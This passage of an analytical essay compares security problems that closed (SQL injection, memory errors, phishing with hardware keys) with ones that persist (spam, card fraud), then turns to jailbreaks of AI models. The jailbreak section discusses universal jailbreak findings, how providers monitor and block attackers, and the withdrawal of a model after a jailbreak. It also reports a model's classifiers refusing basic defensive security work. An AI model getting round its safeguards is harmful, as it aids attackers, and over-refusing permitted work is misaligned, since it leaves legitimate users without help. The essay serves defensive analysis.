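The models had some advantages that a criminal might not have. OpenAI's safeguards were off, a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching. The test therefore didn't measure how well defenders can catch intruders once they are inside. The security firm Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened".

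Still, the result is strong evidence that careful people using good current practice leave weaknesses they don't know about, but weaker evidence that they always must. For $168, the owner of a network like Zero Energy could run the same test before going live, fix what the model found and run it again. Whether a tenth or hundredth run would still find a way in is directly relevant to the third premise, but this single round of tests can't settle that because nobody repaired the network between tests.

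The owner would also need to act before attackers got a similar model. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two openly downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. At that lag, if organisations still patched 10% of their unpatched flaws each month, as Jacobs found in 2019, about half to two-thirds of the flaws revealed by a new closed model would remain unpatched when attackers could download an equally capable one. Defenders may also find the model harder to use than attackers do. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

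### Cohen's proof about viruses

The fourth premise is that no single defence is the best choice against everything the attacker might do. This was true in the inspection game because each check used resources. There is also a mathematical proof that one kind of defence, software that recognises malicious programs, can never be perfect.

Fred Cohen published the proof in *Computer Viruses* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that can copy itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs. He then assumed that a perfect detector exists and derived a contradiction.

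1. Suppose that D is a program that can examine any program at all, always finishes, and always gives the right answer, either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program P that first runs D on P itself. If the answer is "virus", P stops and does nothing more. If the answer is "not a virus", P copies itself into other programs.
3. If D's answer is "virus", P never spreads, so it isn't a virus and the answer is wrong. If D's answer is "not a virus", P spreads, so it is a virus and the answer is wrong again.

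A program can contain or read its own text, so a programmer can write P, and D therefore can't exist. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Henry Rice had already proved a much broader theorem, that every question about what programs compute is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. Researchers have since looked for similar limits on the filters that guard AI models.

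An antivirus company could add a special rule for P, but that would make a new detector, and somebody could write a new P to defeat it. This arms race would continue even if the company had unlimited money and the best programmers.

However, the proof only rules out a D that is always right about both viruses and harmless programs. Suppose a detector lets a program run only if it can show that the program is harmless. No virus gets past it, and Cohen's P isn't a counterexample, because the detector blocks P. It will also block some harmless programs. How much this matters depends on the user. An accountant who needs the same twelve programs every day might never notice, while a programmer who writes a new one every hour would find it unbearable.

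The theorem is also about arbitrary programs, but people who build a system can choose what to write. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program ever stops running, but it is easy to see that a program which adds ten numbers and prints the total will stop. Similarly, engineers can write software in a restricted form that makes a certain kind of mistake impossible, or that lets them prove the mistake is absent, though the restriction also rules out some good programs. Anderson's new compiler would work like this, and such defences have closed some real classes of attack.

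Cohen saw that a system could be safe from viruses without a detector. In the same paper he named the kinds of system that might be protected: those whose users share nothing, those that limit how far shared information can travel, and those that can't treat incoming information as a program. A pocket calculator is the last kind, since typing numbers into it can only make it do arithmetic. The library could build its public catalogue terminal on the same principle, because readers use it only to search for books. The librarian's computer is harder to protect this way, because she needs to open files that readers send her and install new software when the college buys it.

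## Security problems that persisted and problems that closed

Spammers and card fraudsters have been adapting to defences for decades and are still active. Other attackers have lost for good, at least where the right defence is in place. They include people who try to break a modern cipher or phish an employee who logs in with a hardware key.

### Spam after Bill Gates's forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News described three of his proposed methods in *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human can solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that is easy for a few messages but impractical for millions. Gates preferred the third method, in which a stranger would risk a small payment that the recipient could collect if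 the message was unwanted. Speaking about hackers, he also wished that "the bad guys would just do the same stuff they did last year".

*What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006), a blog post from the end of the two years in which Gates had promised a solution, reported that spam had got worse. Spammers were sending it through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so checking where a message came from no longer helped much. They also added random text and put their offers into pictures to fool filters that judged a message by its words. Botnets would have weakened Gates's calculation puzzle too, because the hijacked computers would have done the calculations for the spammers.

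Spam made up about 60% of email when Bill Gates predicted the end of spam, according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*. Some years later Microsoft put the figure at 97%, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* gives 44.99% for 2025. These companies see different email and count it differently, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but spam is still a large part of email.

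Most users see very little spam. Google reports in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that figure and Kaspersky's held for the same mailbox, about one spam message would arrive for every 1,200 ordinary ones. Google can only count the spam that it or its users recognise, so the true share blocked may be lower. Gmail blocks nearly ten million spam messages a minute, so if it misses one in 1,000, about 14 million get through every day.

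Whether Gates was wrong therefore depends on what he meant. A Microsoft spokesman told Datamation at the time that spam would be down to "a very manageable level" and almost an afterthought. That happened for most people, though it took longer than two years. But spam is still managed, not solved, because the filters work only as long as somebody keeps updating them. They are also better at reducing the nuisance of unwanted email than the danger. In its *Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026), APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in three months, 10.1% more than in the previous three.

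### How spammers get paid

In 2008 a group of American computer scientists tampered with a botnet called Storm to measure how profitable spam was. Storm's owners sent orders to their hijacked computers through other hijacked computers. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which then relayed some of these orders. They changed the web links in the spam that passed through these machines. Anyone who clicked a changed link reached a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money or personal details.

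Over 26 days these machines relayed instructions to send almost 350 million pharmacy messages, and 28 people tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million messages. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole botnet may have been bringing in around $7,000 a day in sales for this pharmacy.

Hiring someone to send the spam at the going rate of about $80 per million messages would have cost roughly ten times what the spam earned. The researchers therefore suspected that the Storm botnet's owners were advertising their own pharmacy and paying almost nothing to send the messages. They thought the profits might be thin enough for a new defence to wipe them out, but warned against relying on 28 sales from one campaign. A better filter may not be that defence, because if it halves the sales per million messages,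 a botnet's owner can send twice as many.

Some of the same researchers then bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments to learn which part of the business would be hardest for spammers to replace. A spammer could get a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 and a new web address for less than a dollar. But an account for taking card payments took days or weeks of paperwork, and few banks would knowingly accept such a customer. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

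Companies whose brands the spammers were abusing soon tried the idea. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that the researchers made hundreds of test purchases and passed the details to an anti-counterfeiting organisation. Its members then complained to Visa, whose contracts forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. A bank that ignored a valid complaint faced rising fines. Sellers generally stopped using an account within a month of a complaint. One software company went after every account so fast that it nearly shut down the trade in pirated software, according to Stefan Savage, one of the researchers.

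The pharmacies recovered more often than the software sellers. After a complaint led to a seller losing its account, the researchers were unable to buy from it again in six of 16 cases for software and four of 32 for pharmacies. The pharmacy rate was no higher than for pharmacies that lost an account without a complaint. Most pharmacies had found another bank, but moving still hurt them because the old bank could keep money it held as security, sometimes more than $1 million.

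The sellers also adapted. Some asked new customers for a photo of their driving licence to keep out test buyers, but this drove away nearly all their other new customers too. Others replaced Viagra with an unbranded version so that the brand's owner had no grounds to complain, or told the bank that they were selling cosmetics or groceries. Few could do without card payments. Savage wrote in a comment under the article that sales fell by about 90% when a seller switched to an unfamiliar payment method. He named ransomware as an exception, because frightened victims will learn to use whatever method the criminal demands. Ransomware gangs now take cryptocurrency, so complaints to Visa don't affect them.

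In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, Savage judged that technical defences had "played minor roles, at best" against criminals who work for money. This seems to undervalue filters, which are the reason most people can still use email. But filters block messages, which a spammer can replace for almost nothing. Complaints target something slow and expensive to replace, though they did not end spam either.

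### Chip cards and the move online

The magnetic strip on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a criminal who copies the strip has a working card. A chip holds a secret key that never leaves it and uses the key to calculate a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next one. British banks and shops began switching to chip and PIN in 2004. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost of the switch at £1 billion to £2 billion.

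Chip cards worked quickly in British shops. Losses there fell 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK*. But the new cards still had a magnetic strip, so criminals copied it and used the copies in countries without chip readers. Others used stolen card numbers online or by phone, where nobody checks the chip. The 2006 to 2010 losses below come from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and the later ones from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

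| Losses on UK cards | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £98.6m | £169.8m | £47.6m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Online, phone and mail order | £212.7m | £328.4m | £226.9m | £432.3m | £423.5m |

Card counterfeiting increased at first, then nearly disappeared as other countries installed chip readers. Fraud committed without the physical card is now about twice its 2006 level. Hungary's central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank, noticed the same shift in 2008 towards fraud that chips don't prevent.

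Banks responded to online fraud by sending customers a one-time passcode to confirm a payment. Criminals now phone customers and talk them into reading out the code, which takes more work per pound stolen. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million.

Criminals also persuade people to send the money themselves. British losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, and the types of scam show the same shift on a smaller scale. Scams in which the victim tries to pay a real solicitor or bank but pays a criminal instead made up more than half of the losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. UK Finance says that warnings and checks on the recipient's name can help stop these. They are less help when the victim believes in a fake investment or a fake lover, because the money goes where the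 victim intends. Losses from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams all reached record highs.

The European Banking Authority (2025) reports a similar pattern across Europe, where stronger checks on the payer's identity are still effective against the kinds of fraud they were designed for, while manipulation of the payer is increasing. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2026) describes falling losses from technical attacks and nearly $1 billion of attempted scams in six months.

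Over thirty years, defenders have made card fraud much smaller relative to spending, though it shows no sign of ending. In the early 1990s, fraud cost about 38p for every £100 spent on British cards, going by figures from Levi and Handley (1998). The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* gives 14p for 2004 and 12p for 2008, and UK Finance's figures give 8.4p for 2016 and 5.7p for 2025. Worldwide, Nilson Report's *Darwinium fights cyber fraud from generative AI* gives 6.4 cents per $100 in 2024, down from 6.6 the year before, but the 2024 losses still came to $33.41 billion.

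### Ciphers and the price of one more bit

A cipher's key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and a key of k bits has 2^k possible values. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while giving the user only a slightly longer key to handle.

The American government's old standard cipher, DES, had 56-bit keys, so there were about 72 million billion possible keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours. Its replacement, AES, has keys of at least 128 bits. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys per second would find a DES key in a fraction of a second, but would take about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit AES key.

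AES can also use 256-bit keys. The defender's computer then scrambles each block of data for 14 rounds instead of ten, which is 40% more work, while the attacker's search becomes 2^128 times longer, a number with 39 digits. Even if attackers' computers became 1,000 times faster, adding ten bits to the key would offset the gain.

All this assumes that there is no shortcut. Nobody has proved that, but cryptographers have been trying to break AES since the 1990s, and their best published attack on the full 128-bit version is only a few times faster than trying every key.

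For RSA, an older method that many websites use to prove their identity, people do know a shortcut. Anyone who can split a certain large number N into its two prime factors can work out the secret key. The best known method for ordinary computers needs very roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. This grows more slowly than 2^k, so RSA needs much longer keys than AES does, but it still grows far faster than the owner's costs. When the key length doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, the owner's calculations become about eight times slower. The attacker's become about a billion times slower.

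The formula also lets people see how much safety margin remains. Researchers try to factor numbers from a published list of RSA numbers, and the record was 512 bits in 1999, 768 in 2009 and 829 in 2020. It was broken twice in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

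By the formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, which is why Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now within reach of many organisations with large numbers of such chips. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. NIST told American government agencies to stop relying on 1,024-bit keys after 2013. The defenders could foresee this attack and switch to longer keys more than a decade early, which spam filterers can never do.

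A better method of attack could still remove the protection that longer keys give. A large quantum computer would factor 2,048-bit numbers easily, and longer RSA keys would be little help, so NIST published replacements for RSA in 2024. Against AES, such a computer would at best reduce the attacker's work to that of breaking a key half as long, and a 256-bit key would still be ample. People who use ciphers therefore still have to replace them, but only every few decades and on a planned schedule.

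### Database commands with blanks in them

The college library's login page was open to SQL injection because the programmer put the visitor's input directly into a database command. A parameterised query sends the command and the input separately.

1. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it: find the user whose name is (blank) and whose password is (blank).
2. The database works out what this command does.
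3. The program sends what the visitor typed, and the database uses it to fill the blanks.

Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. The command is fixed before the input arrives, so if an attacker types part of a command into the username field, the database just looks for a user with that name and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to block suspicious words or characters, so a user called O'Brien can log in with her apostrophe. This separation is much harder to arrange for an AI model, which reads commands and data as one text.

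Leaving blanks in a database command for user input takes programmers almost no extra work, and most programming languages have supported it for many years. Some parts of a command, such as a table name, can't be left blank in this way, so programmers who need to vary them have to choose from a fixed list. SQL injection survives where people don't use this method. Hackers were writing about the flaw in 1998, yet in 2023 criminals found one in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Programmers who follow the rule design the attack out of new systems, but old code and careless new code still allow it.

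### Languages that refuse to make the mistake

Much of the world's most important software is written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory. A program might set aside space for a 20-letter name and then accept 200 letters. The extra letters overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can take over the program. A program may also keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, when something else is already stored there.

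Rust, a language first released in a stable version in 2015, prevents both mistakes. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use that memory after the owner has given it up. The finished program also checks that it isn't reading or writing past the end of a list. Rust comes close to what Anderson suggested in 2001, that a new compiler might one day remove every bug of a certain type.

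Google has greatly reduced memory errors in Android, its operating system for phones, mostly without rewriting old code. They made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Google reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google wrote more and more of its new code in Rust and kept fixing the errors it found in the old code. Memory errors are most common in recent code, so the total dropped quickly once programmers added fewer new ones.

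Google counted one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. It estimated about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can hardly explain a difference of several thousand times. Rust lets programmers switch off some of the checks in marked sections, for jobs such as accessing hardware directly. Reviewers still have to look for memory errors there, but those sections are a small part of the code.

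### Passwords that employees can't give away

A phisher sends an employee to a fake login page, collects her password and types it into the real page. A one-time code doesn't stop him, because he can collect that through the fake page too and use it within seconds.

A hardware key is a small device that the employee plugs in or taps, and it holds a different secret for each website. When she logs in, the site sends a random number, and her browser passes this to the key together with the address of the page she is on. The key returns a signature valid only for that address. A fake page has a different address, so the real site will reject any signature the phisher gets. Lowe's repair to the Needham-Schroeder protocol worked the same way, by putting a name into the message so that nobody could pass it off as meant for someone else.

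An employee who logs in with a hardware key can be completely fooled and still be unable to hand over the key's secret, because she doesn't know it. Google began requiring hardware keys in early 2017, and in 2018 it reported no confirmed takeovers of work accounts since. It had more than 85,000 employees, many of them attractive targets.

A 2022 attack offers a better comparison because it targeted two companies at about the same time. Phishers texted staff at Twilio and Cloudflare links to fake login pages. Some Twilio employees entered their passwords, and the phishers got into the company's systems. Three Cloudflare employees also entered theirs, but the phishers couldn't log in with them because Cloudflare required hardware keys.

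### What the closed cases share

In each of these cases, defenders could state exactly what must not happen. Text from the login box must never run as a command. A program must never write outside the memory it owns. Nobody may read the message without the key or log in without the device. These rules don't depend on the attacker's intentions, so defenders don't have to guess them.

Nobody can define spam with a rule that a machine can check. The same advertisement for cheap watches is spam to one person and welcome to another who signed up for it, so the filter has to guess what the recipient wants. Card fraud became hard to define in a similar way. A machine can check the rule "no payment without the customer's approval", but it can't check "no payment that the customer approves because somebody has lied to her".

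The problems that closed also have a boundary that the attacker's input can't cross. The database fixes the command before it receives whatever the attacker types into the login box. The browser reports a phishing page's address even if the page is a perfect copy of the real login page. A spam filter has no such boundary, because it has to let strangers' messages through, and the spammer writes the text that it has to classify.

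The defence also takes little enough effort to leave on all the time. In the inspection game, the company stopped checking its logs because each check cost money, and then the intruder came back. Nobody has a similar reason to stop using parameterised queries when attacks are rare. It helps even more if people don't have to choose the defence. Rust's checks apply unless the programmer deliberately turns them off, and Google required its employees to use security keys. SQL injection has lasted longer than it needed to, partly because pasting text into a command is still the easiest way to write a query in many languages.

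These conditions also explain why counterfeiting is now less than 1% of British card fraud. Banks could define a counterfeit card exactly, the chip's key stayed out of counterfeiters' reach, and the check ran automatically at every till with a chip reader. Most of the remaining fraud doesn't meet these conditions.

This pattern comes from only four successes, and a different four might have suggested another. The health workers who eradicated smallpox, for example, had no cheap defence that was always on. But the pattern also fits the failures, and a designer can look for it before attacks begin.

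### Whether the attackers just moved elsewhere

One objection is that these fixes made nobody safer, because attackers went elsewhere. *How to Think About Security Failures*, an opinion piece for computer scientists, gives an example. Alice runs a group of computers and gives her users one-time passwords, so that a stolen password is worthless. Eve, who has secretly taken over the machine Bob works on, waits until he logs in and then uses his open connection. Alice has completely solved password theft, but she still has an intruder, who is now harder to notice. The essay concludes that each fix pushes attackers towards whatever is still unprotected. *How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* describes the history of firewalls in similar terms.

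Eve's trick would also work against a hardware key, and a thief who can't phish the librarian can still try to trick her over the phone. So the reply is right that a system may remain vulnerable after one of its problems has closed. On this view, some security problems are solved, but the security of a whole system is only managed. That fits the argument for permanence, whose conclusion was about whole systems.

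But British figures suggest that some of the harm goes away instead of moving elsewhere. Between 2008 and 2010, losses from counterfeit cards fell by £122 million. Online losses also fell, by £101 million, when they should have risen if the criminals had simply moved there. Total losses from all the fraud that UK Finance counts, including scams, rose about 6% between 2020 and 2025, but prices rose a good deal more, so losses fell in real terms. The figures leave out people who never told their bank, who may be more common among scam victims.

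This is roughly what one would expect if criminals choose sensibly. Someone who copied cards in 2004 presumably did so because it paid better than his other options. When it stopped working, he had to turn to the next best option, which took more effort or paid less, and some card copiers probably found that it wasn't worth doing.

A type of fraud that is worse for the criminal can still be worse for his victims. The average British card fraud in 2025 took £158, and banks refund almost all such cases, while the average scam took about £2,300. The scam victim may also have lost someone she thought loved her, which a total in pounds doesn't measure.

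Displacement can also change who is in danger. If a government could break modern ciphers, it could read everyone's messages as they crossed the network. Because it can't, it has to choose which phones to break into, often with expensive spyware. A journalist whose messages it badly wants to read may be no safer than before, but millions of other people are safer.

Displacement also doesn't show that the contest will never end. If a building has five doors and the owner bricks up one, burglars will use the other four until he has secured all five. Concluding from "attackers move" that "security is never solved" also requires the third premise, that there will always be another way in worth using. The closed cases don't refute that premise, but each of them removes one way in.

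### Why closed problems are easy to overlook

People stop talking about a security problem once it closes. Another year in which no eavesdropper breaks AES, for example, isn't news. Companies hire security engineers to work on whatever is still going wrong, and if those engineers judge the field by the problems they work on, they will think it more hopeless than its record warrants.

The way people publish security statistics makes progress harder to see. When memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to less than 20%, the share of all other kinds rose from 24% to more than 80%, which would have happened even if their number hadn't grown. OWASP's list of the most serious risks to web applications has ten entries however many risks programmers eliminate. Injection attacks, including SQL injection, fell from first place on the list in 2017 to fifth in 2025.

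The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because someone who secretly breaks a cipher has every reason to keep quiet. Britain read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine for most of the Second World War, and the public didn't learn of it until the 1970s. A few problems that look closed today may still be open because someone has found an attack and kept it secret.

A fairer test would start from a list of problems made before anyone knew which would be solved. The Morris worm of 1988 provides a very short one, since it spread by exploiting a memory error and guessing passwords, among other methods. Both weaknesses remained largely unsolved for more than 25 years, until Rust and modern hardware keys arrived within about a year of each other, and both are still common on older systems. In 2010, two decades of evidence supported the prediction that programmers would always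 make memory errors and employees would always have passwords to steal, but the prediction was wrong about what engineers could build.

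## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Defenders solved SQL injection, password phishing and memory errors because they had a rule that a machine could check and a boundary that the attacker's input couldn't cross. They have neither against jailbreaks. A developer doesn't want its model to help anyone attack a hospital's computers, but no program can reliably check for this, because the same explanation may help the hospital's own staff. The model also has to read the attacker's text, because it is built to answer strangers. In both respects, jailbreaks are more like spam than like SQL injection.

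The argument that security problems are never solved first assumes that attackers will keep a motive. That premise holds easily, since some people jailbreak models for fun, some for money, and a few to do serious harm. The other premises need evidence.

### Tests of resistance

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two years of testing. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, though some took much more work than others. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, describes the time needed rising from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, about the same ratio.

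Biology is one of the subjects that developers guard most heavily. Davies put the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't expect better models to become safe by themselves. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards.

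AISI's testers can get help that a criminal lacks. When they examined OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also let them read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections so that they could test the others separately. A jailbreak found this way shows that the safeguards have a gap, but an outsider would probably need longer to find it.

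Defenders and attackers both made advances in 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that in January nobody found a universal jailbreak for a new Anthropic defence in 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. In February AISI developed a stronger attack method. In April its testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

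This is good evidence for the second premise, that attackers learn from each defence. It is also a reason not to extrapolate from the 40-fold improvement. Another improvement of that size would have raised seven hours to 280, whereas the figure for GPT-5.5 was six hours. That figure was for hacking instead of biology, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest a steady increase.

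In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with expert guidance. The harmful requests covered five subjects, including chemical weapons and hacking, and the researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

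| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided tries | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. If so, most of the difference between $58 and $14,000 comes from how much work the companies did. A company can also improve in one subject and slip in another. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four subjects.

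The zeros are harder to interpret, because a test of 1,000 random jailbreaks can miss many that work. If 0.3% of all possible combinations of FAR.AI's building blocks worked on a model, the test would still find none about 5% of the time. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% is more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. If only one combination in a million worked, there would still be more than 100, and the test would almost certainly find none of them.

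A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out every method that changes the attack in response to the model's answers, so their test had no adaptive adversary. It shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can withstand someone who tries a long list of known tricks, as many criminals will. The $14,000 figure does not estimate the cost to an attacker who learns from each failure.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working against Astra, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI's classifiers might still block the answer, but the risk depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets.

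### What AI companies have that spam filters lack

Spammers and malware writers can practise against a filter in private, but someone attacking a model on a company's servers has to send every attempt to the company. The company can therefore see failed attempts as well as successful ones, and may notice a hundred odd requests before the one that works. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, although the rule carries "real costs" with customers.

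The company can also update its safeguards for everyone at once, because a new classifier runs on its own computers and nobody else has to install it, as they would a software patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The delay often comes earlier, because researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. OpenAI keeps a rapid-response team on duty around the clock and tests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier ones.

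Finally, the company can close accounts. If an attacker needs 2,000 attempts to find a jailbreak and the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, he needs 100 accounts. At $20 each, they cost $2,000, which would bother a hobbyist but not a government. If identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $200, he needs $20,000, and each account gives the company another chance to notice that they all belong to the same person. A spammer, by comparison, can replace a hijacked computer for a cent or less.

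These advantages disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. They also help more against a crowd of attackers than against one careful group. A company can find a jailbreak that spreads on a public forum by reading the forum, but it may never notice one that a group keeps secret and uses twice.

CNAS argues that all models are vulnerable in principle, because training gives a model only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. This supports the original third premise, that systems never run out of weaknesses. The amended premise requires weaknesses worth exploiting, so the price of finding one matters. A fraudster hoping to make $500 won't spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, but someone who wants to kill thousands of people might spend far more, so no price is certain to stop him.

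Some experts have become more hopeful about defences against people who use AI to cause as much harm as possible. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of problem for a decade, was "fairly bearish" until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

### The price in harmless requests

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

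The company could make the classifier less strict, so that it blocked 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then block about 1,000 harmless requests instead of 9,999, but it would let through five harmful ones instead of one. An attacker who learns which five got through will send more like them. The better setting depends on how much harm the requests could do, so the looser one is probably better for ordinary insults and the stricter one for requests about nerve gas.

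For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked a much wider band of probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch. It passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still got an answer. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security staff reported that the model wouldn't do basic defensive work, and its guardrails became a joke among them on launch day. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to hacking.

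Each month without an incident makes a strict classifier seem less worth the harmless requests it blocks, as with the log checks in the inspection game. Better classifiers can reduce the pressure to loosen safeguards. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on its Opus 5 model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

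Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because Fable 5's classifiers detected the hacking and handed the work to Opus 4.8.

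Both models were offline by Friday. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) gives the sequence of events that several news organisations reported. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. At 5:21 the next afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

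The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

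Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government published little about its evidence, but an official told Axios, in a remark Nolan quotes, that other models on the market posed less risk because they hadn't reached Mythos's level of ability.

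Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had produced, while the officials seem to have worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable. A jailbreak that produces something minor does little damage, but the same method might also produce something dangerous. Anthropic eventually fixed this jailbreak, but someone will always find another. If officials withdrew a model whenever anyone found a narrow way around its safeguards, they would in effect be demanding safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic argued that this standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading company.

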